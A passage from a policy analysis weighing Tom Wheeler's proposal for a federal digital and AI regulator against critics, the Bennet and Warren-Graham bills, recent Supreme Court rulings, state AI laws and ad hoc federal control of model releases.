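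But a toy has to meet the radio standard before it goes on sale, so the example is closer to prior approval than Wheeler suggests. Radio interference is also easy to measure in a laboratory, while the harm an AI model does depends largely on who uses it and for what. A model that can write a convincing letter for a charity, for example, can also write one for a swindler.

### Rules for every provider

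The 2020 proposal was mainly about dominant platforms, but in 2024 Wheeler wanted all AI providers to have public-interest responsibilities. The change follows from his focus on effects, because a fake recording made with a free model can deceive people as easily as one made with a Google product.

It also weakens his best answer on regulatory capture, which was that start-ups would have few rules to obey. If a code applies to everyone, large companies have a reason to fill it with tests and paperwork that small ones cannot afford. Matching the rules to the risk would only partly help, because a company with two employees can sell software that screens job applicants, and Wheeler would presumably want strict rules for that software.

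More recently, Wheeler has returned his attention to the dominant firms. In *Governing the AI transition* (Brookings, February 2026), he describes AI as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. He expects models to become cheap and interchangeable, so their owners would look to applications for profit. They could then use their control of the lower layers to keep other application developers out. His agency would therefore begin by requiring fair access to computing power, models and distribution, then turn to safety audits, civil rights and consumer protection.

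Wheeler says the order matters because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. This conflates the access a safety inspector needs to examine a model with the access a competitor wants in order to build a business on it. Congress could give inspectors access without giving it to competitors. Safety rules therefore do not have to wait for fair access, though fair access may be good policy for the market.

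### The case for existing agencies

Adam Thierer had by now moved from the Mercatus Center to the R Street Institute, another think tank that favours free markets. In June 2023 he and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, responded to the Senate hearing in the institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They mainly criticised Altman's licensing proposal and the idea of an agency that would approve AI applications before release. Wheeler proposes neither, but they also oppose any new agency for AI, and those arguments apply to his proposal.

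They begin with the size of the government, which has 2.1 million civilian workers and more than 430 departments. Many of those departments were already considering AI in their own fields. The highway safety regulator can recall a dangerous car whether the fault lies in the brakes or the software, and the FTC can act against deceptive algorithms. This shows that many agencies have legal powers, but it is little evidence that their staff understand AI. Blair Levin, a former FCC chief of staff, told a conference in February 2026 that the government was "dumb and stupid" about AI, and to some extent deliberately so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026). If the ignorance is deliberate, a new agency might have the same problem.

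Thierer and Chilson's argument about expertise is better. Congress creates a specialised agency to bring together people who know a subject, but AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in every industry. Engineers in one office could share what they know about how models work, but they would not learn from this how many mistakes a medical tool may safely make or when the police should rely on facial recognition. Other agencies already employ people who study such questions. Thierer and Chilson conclude that a regulator of all AI would become a small copy of the whole government, or a "shadow legislator" in place of Congress.

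As in Wheeler's toy example, the FCC sets standards for devices from many industries, but only for their use of the radio spectrum, so its engineers need to know about only one subject. Wheeler, by contrast, wants his agency to deal with privacy, competition, misinformation and safety, as well as future developments in AI.

Thierer (2024) extended the argument in written testimony for a March 2024 House subcommittee hearing on President Biden's executive order on AI. He did not discuss Wheeler. He defended permissionless innovation, the principle that companies may launch new products without prior approval and government deals with problems afterwards. He said that America has never had a "Federal Computer Commission" and that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital companies are American. He wanted Congress to let existing agencies and the courts try before it added a new bureaucracy or a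 licensing system.

The internet did grow without an agency of its own, but American companies had other advantages, including a large home market. The FCC also regulated the networks that carried internet traffic. Wheeler points out that it conducted more than 100 rulemakings and other actions under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which was meant to open communications markets to competition. He credits open networks with letting Google and Facebook reach their first users. This history supports Thierer's case against licensing websites or software more than it supports a hands-off approach to the companies that control essential infrastructure.

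### Where the two sides differ

Wheeler and Thierer both reject licences because they think licences protect established companies from newcomers. Both also want to regulate results rather than methods. Thierer told Congress to judge AI systems by what they produce instead of what goes into them, and he praised standards that companies, government and other groups work out together. Wheeler would write a code in a similar way. They disagree about whether those standards should be binding and whether a new agency should enforce them.

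Neither Wheeler nor Thierer says much about the main argument for a licence, which is that if a single release could cause a catastrophe, a fine afterwards would be of little use. Altman told the senators that AI could go "quite wrong". Wheeler answers that nearer problems deserve attention first, and that Biden's order required developers to have red teams attack their systems to find flaws, without requiring a licence. But a test protects the public only if someone can stop the release when the results are bad, and that power is close to a power to license. The idea has survived Wheeler's and Thierer's objections. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham put a licence for the largest platforms into their 2023 bill, and the federal government controlled some model releases in 2026 without a licensing law.

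Wheeler answered the case for existing agencies before Thierer and Chilson made it. In April 2023 he accepted that each agency would handle AI in its own field, but wrote that piecemeal action by separate regulators does not amount to a national policy. He often quoted Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, who said that existing law had no exemption for AI, but he added that the FTC's main statute dates from 1914.

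The reply is convincing where the problem lies in the model rather than in one use of it. If a bank, a hospital and an employer all build on the same model and it has a hidden flaw, their three regulators may each find a symptom without having the power to make the developer fix the cause. Some rules, such as a requirement to tell people they are talking to a machine, also belong to no particular industry. But this supports a body that deals with general-purpose models much more than one that oversees every application.

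Thierer has since moved some way towards such a body. In September 2025 he urged Congress to override many state AI laws and to put federal officials in charge of the safety of the most advanced ("frontier") models. Thierer (2025) would give this work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more money and authority if necessary. He was also open to "light-touch" federal rules on transparency or liability. Giving NIST responsibility for frontier models is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that there is little to gain from concentrating expertise on AI. His proposal still differs from Wheeler's, because NIST belongs to the Commerce Department and mostly writes voluntary standards, while Wheeler wants an independent commission that can impose fines.

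Supporters of a new regulator have not settled how to divide the work either. In March 2026 the New Digital Regulator Summit's *Research Agenda* (2026) still listed the regulator's overlap with the FTC, the FCC and NIST as an open question. Khan herself called on Congress in October 2026 to help regulate AI and described self-regulation by large technology companies as a proven failure, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Her appeal supports Wheeler's view that existing law is not enough, though the FTC could enforce a new law as well as a new agency could.

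The companies have meanwhile moved from licences towards something like Wheeler's codes. Google's *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) proposed an industry-backed standards body under federal oversight, with voluntary audits. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested modelling such a body on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). Wheeler had cited FINRA as a precedent in 2020 and 2023. His proposal differs in that he wants the public involved in the drafting and an agency that can punish violations. Without those, a standards body would be the kind of voluntary scheme he had seen fail in the wireless industry.

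The law professor Stavros Gadinis also prefers independent standards and audits because, he warns, the White House would control an AI agency (Gadinis 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). Earlier critics did not emphasise this risk. Wheeler's design depends on commissioners who can resist such pressure. If a president can direct them, binding codes become more dangerous than voluntary ones, because the president could use the codes against companies he dislikes.

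### Can a code keep up with AI?

Wheeler's case for a new kind of agency depends heavily on its agility. In his 2023 article, he does not say how long the code process would take, but the 2020 design allowed up to nine months for drafting and public comment.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models could then manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, the horizon would grow between five and six times during the nine months a code was in preparation. Models would be handling tasks of about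 150 hours, or nearly four working weeks, before the commissioners began their own review.

The result depends on the estimate. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, at which rate the horizon would grow a little more than fourfold in nine months. A post on the forum LessWrong, *METR time horizons*, points out that progress may also be faster on software than elsewhere because AI companies concentrate on coding. Still, even an agency that bypassed the Council would normally need six months, enough for the horizon to triple. Britain's regulator took about 17 months to impose its first requirement on Google, which is more than four and a half doublings at METR's latest rate.

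Wheeler can answer that codes govern effects, not capabilities. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself as a machine, or that a cloud company must offer its competitors the same terms as its own developers, does not go out of date when chatbots become better at programming. He made a version of this point in February 2026, writing that technology moves too fast for policymakers to define its specifics and that they should regulate how its owners behave.

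This is a good answer for rules of that kind, but new capabilities can also bring new effects. A code written for chatbots that answer questions might not cover an AI agent that sends emails and spends its user's money. Codes that prescribe safety tests would become outdated fastest, because a test that is difficult for one model may be trivial for the next. The agency would have to revise those codes repeatedly, so the nine months would matter a great deal.

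The duty of care could cover the gaps, since it would bind companies even where no code existed. But a company could not be sure what such a broad duty required until the agency or a court had ruled on a case, usually after someone had suffered harm. Wheeler's agency would then regulate the newest AI systems much as Thierer thinks regulators should.

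## The bills in Congress and what was done instead

Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, introduced the bill closest to Wheeler's design in May 2022. His Digital Platform Commission Act would create a five-member federal commission to regulate digital platforms. Peter Welch of Vermont introduced a nearly identical bill in the House. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, traced the bill's ideas to a 2019 book by its senior vice president, Harold Feld, and to advocacy by several of its own people, including its former president Gene Kimmelman, who wrote the 2020 paper with Wheeler. Bennet also used Wheeler's historical argument. His office's *Bennet Introduces Landmark Legislation to Establish Federal Commission to Oversee Digital Platforms* (2022) places the commission in a line of expert agencies that runs from the Food and Drug Administration in 1906 to the Consumer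 Financial Protection Bureau after the 2008 crisis.

### Bennet's commission

Bennet and Welch, by then a senator, reintroduced the bill on May 18, 2023, two days after Sam Altman's testimony. Axios reported that the hearing had given the idea momentum (*Bennet updates digital agency bill*, 2023). The first version covered algorithms that determine how a platform presents information to its users (Sen. Michael Bennet's office, *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary*, 2022). The *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate) added algorithms that make decisions or generate content. It would also have required the commission to write a design code to protect children and to start work on age-verification standards.

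Even so, the bill would reach AI mainly where a platform uses it. It defines a digital platform as an online service that is an intermediary between users, and between users and either sellers or the service itself. The definition mentions content generated by algorithms, which suggests that the sponsors had chatbots in mind. But it joins its two halves with "and", so a company could argue that a chatbot whose users never interact with one another is not a platform. The strictest rules would apply only to "systemically important" platforms, which must have "significant engagement among users". That describes Facebook better than Google's search engine, and a company that sells its AI model only to other businesses would probably not qualify. Wheeler's bottleneck test would fit those companies better, because it depends on whether other firms need them to reach customers.

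The bill is also weaker than Wheeler's design on the two common-law duties. He wanted Congress to enact the duty of care and the duty to deal, but Bennet's bill mentions them only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that binds nobody, and only where they are "relevant and practical". The commission would have 180 days to decide whether to make rules for systemically important platforms on moving data and connecting rival services. The law firm Akin Gump's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023) describes audits and public risk assessments as requirements, but the bill leaves those to the commission too. The children's design code is the main rule the commission would have to write.

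The bill does, however, settle questions about the Code Council that the 2020 paper left open. The Council would have 18 members, six of them from platforms, six from public interest groups, universities and similar backgrounds, and six technical experts. The commission's chair would appoint them with the other commissioners' approval, and members outside the platform group generally could not have a financial stake in the companies. Industry's share would fall from half to a third, but at least three of the six platform seats would go to systemically important platforms or their associations, and the bill reserves none for small companies.

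The process is slower than Wheeler's. The Council would vote on a code between 180 and 360 days after starting work, and the public would then have 45 to 90 days to comment. At its slowest this would take about 15 months, compared with nine in the 2020 design, and the commission would still have to issue a formal rule. The commission could also make rules without the Council, and would have to review each code at least every five years, which is a long time for a code about AI.

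A platform that knowingly broke the law could face civil penalties of up to 15 per cent of its annual global revenue. Anyone claiming to have suffered damage could complain to the commission or sue in federal court, and state attorneys general could also sue. The commission would have more influence over mergers than Wheeler's DPA, which could only advise. The FTC and the Justice Department would have to give the commission's recommendation "substantial weight", and could block a merger that broke no antitrust law if it conflicted with the commission's other purposes. The bill requires no licence and would exempt small platforms and news organisations, an exemption that answers the fear that a start-up would face the same rules as Google.

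The 2023 bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended, though LegiScan's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) still lists it as pending there. Welch and Bennet reintroduced it in September 2026, according to *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create ‘Digital FCC’* (Keith, 2026).

### Warren and Graham's licence

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a second bill, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, on July 27, 2023. Its 158 pages cover competition, privacy, content moderation and national security. The new commission would share enforcement with the FTC and the Justice Department, according to *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023), from Warren's office. Some of the national security rules have no counterpart in Wheeler's proposal. One would require a company running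 a dominant platform to have either American owners or an American subsidiary with a majority of U.S. citizens on its board, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023 including ownership rule*.

The bill differs from Wheeler's and Bennet's proposals mainly in its use of licences, which an Office of Licensing would issue to dominant platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency for AI and Other Digital Things* singled out licensing as new in a bill whose provisions mostly resembled earlier ones. Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* called it the first bill to propose licences for dominant technology firms. The commission could revoke a licence for repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct that had seriously harmed consumers.

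This bill would license only companies that are already dominant, so a start-up could compete with Google without a licence. Wheeler's main argument against licences, that they shut out newcomers, therefore doesn't apply. The licence would mostly be a way to punish companies, and a rather clumsy one, because revoking it could close a service that millions of people and businesses use every day. A commission would hesitate to do that, and the company would know it. A fine of 15 per cent of revenue is easier to impose.

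This bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and got no further, according to LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023). In January 2024 the four sponsors of the two bills jointly asked the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, to support a new independent agency, Sen. Peter Welch's office announced in *Sen. Welch Joins Sens. Bennet, Graham and Warren in Urging Congressional Leadership* (2024). They agreed that an agency was needed, though their bills differed on licences.

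### What the bills' critics said

Thomas Lenard of the Technology Policy Institute criticised the first version of Bennet's bill in June 2022, in RealClearPolicy's *The Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be a Big Mistake*. He thought the commission would have power over nearly everything a platform does, backed by enormous fines, and that light regulation in America had helped produce the world's leading technology companies. He also objected that neither the commission nor its Code Council would have to weigh a rule's costs against its benefits. The 2023 text includes a call for the commission to balance risks against "other interests", but only in the non-binding statement, and Congress could easily add a binding requirement.

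Lenard's history of regulation is more damaging to Wheeler's case. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Wheeler cites as a precedent, stopped railways from dropping unprofitable services and let truckers fix prices above the competitive level. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept air fares high until Congress deregulated the airlines. Wheeler can answer that both agencies practised the utility-style regulation he rejects. That answer works less well against Lenard's FCC example. Lenard blames the agency's policies for artificially creating local telephone companies, most of which went bankrupt. Those companies depended on rules giving them access to incumbents' networks, which is close to a duty to deal. The bankruptcies show that a regulator can create competitors that survive only on the terms it sets, but they do not prove that access rules cannot work, because many other telecoms firms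 also failed when the dot-com boom ended.

His complaint about the breadth of Bennet's bill also applies to Wheeler's proposal, because the DPA would have a similarly broad remit, but his complaint that the bill would expand merger law does not.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, responded to Warren and Graham on the day they introduced their bill. Its vice president, Daniel Castro, argued that the senators had misdiagnosed the problem. He said most people go online to watch silly videos and catch up with friends, and do not face an onslaught of abuse and trafficking (ITIF, 2023). That is true of the average user, but a danger that affects only one user in a thousand still affects a million people on a service with a billion users. Wheeler's case also depends more on market power and privacy than on the crimes Castro mentions.

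Castro warns that licences would expose platforms to political interference. Wheeler opposes licences, so the warning does not apply directly to his proposal, but an official who wants a platform to remove or promote certain speech could instead threaten it with a fine or an investigation. Castro would rather have Congress identify and fill particular gaps in the law, which is as much an alternative to Wheeler's proposal as to the senators' bill.

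Mark MacCarthy, who has written a book in favour of a digital regulator, answered this in Brookings' *Congress eyes establishing a digital regulator* (2023) by arguing that even a narrow law needs somebody to work out its details. The EU gave people the right to move their data between companies, but regulators had to decide what that covered. They included the records of a user's dealings with other people and excluded what a company had inferred about the user. They also barred the receiving company from using those other people's details for marketing, to protect their privacy. A competition regulator might prefer to allow such marketing, because a new social network needs to find customers. MacCarthy wants one agency to weigh privacy against competition in such cases.

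However, his example does not require a new agency. MacCarthy accepts that Congress could first give the work to the FTC and move it later, as happened with the SEC, which began as a bureau of the FTC. Several bills in Congress have taken this approach. Representative Lori Trahan's Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022 would have put a new bureau inside the FTC (Tech Policy Press, *Digital Platform Commission Act Introduced in U.S. Senate*). *Annotated Bibliography* (Lenhart and Ramzanali, 2026) also lists a bipartisan 2022 privacy bill that would have created a privacy bureau there.

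### Can Congress still create an independent agency?

Wheeler designed the DPA for a legal system in which a president could not easily dismiss the members of a regulatory commission. The Supreme Court ended most of that protection on June 29, 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, it ruled 6–3 that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove FTC commissioners, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed such restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably no longer protect the members of any commission that wields executive power. According to the Court, executive power includes writing binding rules for private parties, judging cases in-house and suing in the government's name. The DPA would wield such power, since it would write binding rules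 and punish those who broke them.

On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new digital agency would not have.

Congress can therefore still create an expert commission, but probably not one whose members are safe from dismissal. Bennet's 2023 bill does not try to restrict removal. It sets a quorum of three and allows up to three commissioners from one party, so a president could dismiss the other two and still have a working commission. The Congressional Research Service thinks supermajority rules remain possible, so Congress could require four votes out of five for any new code, which would mean at least one vote from outside the president's party. But such rules can slow or even stop an agency, which is a serious drawback for a regulator meant to keep up with AI. They also would not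 make a commission enforce its codes against a company the president favours.

Other rulings limit what the agency could do with its powers. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency. The FCC revived Wheeler's net neutrality policy in 2024, but a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike it down in January 2025.

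The general duties that Wheeler and his co-authors wanted are now the riskiest way to write the law. Suppose the agency used a general duty to deal to make a cloud company rent computing power to a rival AI developer. The company would argue that Congress had never mentioned cloud computing, and the court would owe the agency's view no deference. The court might also apply *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political importance. A statute that named cloud computing and explicitly authorized the agency to set the terms of access would be more likely to survive in court, but Congress would have to amend it when the technology changed.

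The agency might also be unable to impose fines on its own. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, the defendant has a right to a jury trial. A platform facing a penalty of 15 per cent of its revenue would surely claim the same right. If the courts agreed, the agency would have to sue to impose the fine, and it would lose some of the speed that Wheeler wants.

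These rulings also weaken the alternative that Spiwak and Thierer prefer, because *Slaughter* was about the FTC. A president can now direct the existing regulator as easily as a new one. But a new regulator would have additional powers over companies that carry much of the country's news and political argument, so the ruling strengthens the case for caution.

### Oversight without a new agency

Several states have passed their own AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million, whereas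 Bennet's cap would allow a fine of $75 million on a platform with revenue of $500 million. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws partly resemble Wheeler's approach because they spare small companies and let developers choose their own safety methods. But each developer writes its own framework, and no body like a Code Council develops a common standard. The laws also give his critics evidence that government can set rules in advance without a new federal agency. Their different deadlines, however, are a small example of the inconsistency that a federal rule could remove.

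The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws without replacing them. Broadband Breakfast reported that an executive order of December 2025 proposed to withhold federal broadband money from states with AI laws the administration considers "onerous". Sen. Peter Welch, who wants a federal regulator, joined a bill in January 2026 to block the order, according to his office's *Welch Joins Legislation to Block Trump's Illegal Executive Order* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump. Florida meanwhile went to court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

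The FTC has acted under its existing powers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). This supports Thierer's view that old statutes can apply to new technology. But Axios reported that month that Anthropic had said the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models. If so, the two companies may learn what the FTC expects through a private inquiry, while their competitors have to guess. Wheeler's codes would at least apply to everyone and be open to public comment.

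The federal government has gone furthest in controlling the release of models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats this as licensing in practice. Whitford's *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House* (2026) reports that Trahan called federal AI policy "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" while promoting a transparency bill she wrote with a Republican.

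This is awkward for Wheeler's critics, because the government used existing laws to demand the kind of permission they feared a new agency would require. It published no general standard that developers could read in advance, and in November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. An agency that had to take comments and explain its decisions would be easier to challenge in court. But the episode doesn't clearly support Wheeler's proposal either. After *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss the agency's commissioners if they resisted him, and Wheeler's design would not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls again.

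### Newer designs for a regulator

In March 2025 two advocates of a digital regulator, Feld and Lisa Macpherson, published *Building the Digital Platform Commission*, a design based partly on a workshop with 25 experts. According to Public Knowledge, it proposes an independent commission similar to the FCC that would set standards, do research and sue companies directly. Going to court would avoid the difficulty over in-house fines but bring back some of the delay Wheeler complains about. The design also puts AI tools under the same agency as platforms, which Bennet's bill does only in part.

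Many of the people behind such proposals met in Washington in February 2026, at a summit that George Washington University's Institute for Data, Democracy and Politics held with the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. Kimmelman and Feld took part. The organisers had found more than 20 proposals and studies, including a 2008 plan for a Federal Search Commission, so others had suggested a specialised regulator both before and after Wheeler.

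The questions that came out of the summit show that much of the design is still open. In *A Research Agenda to Inform Policy Design for a New Digital Regulator*, Lenhart and Ramzanali (2026) ask whether a commission is still better than a single director, given the changes in the law. Commissioners whom a president can dismiss may still argue and publish dissents, but they no longer offer the independence that was the main reason for having a commission. Lenhart and Ramzanali also ask whether the regulator should issue licences.

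Bennet's 2023 bill authorised $100 million for the agency's first year, rising to $500 million, but Congress would have to approve the spending each year and could cut the agency's funding if it disliked a rule. One alternative is a fee on the industry, like the one drug companies pay to the Food and Drug Administration. A fee would make the agency less dependent on Congress, but it could also give the agency a financial reason to keep the largest companies content.
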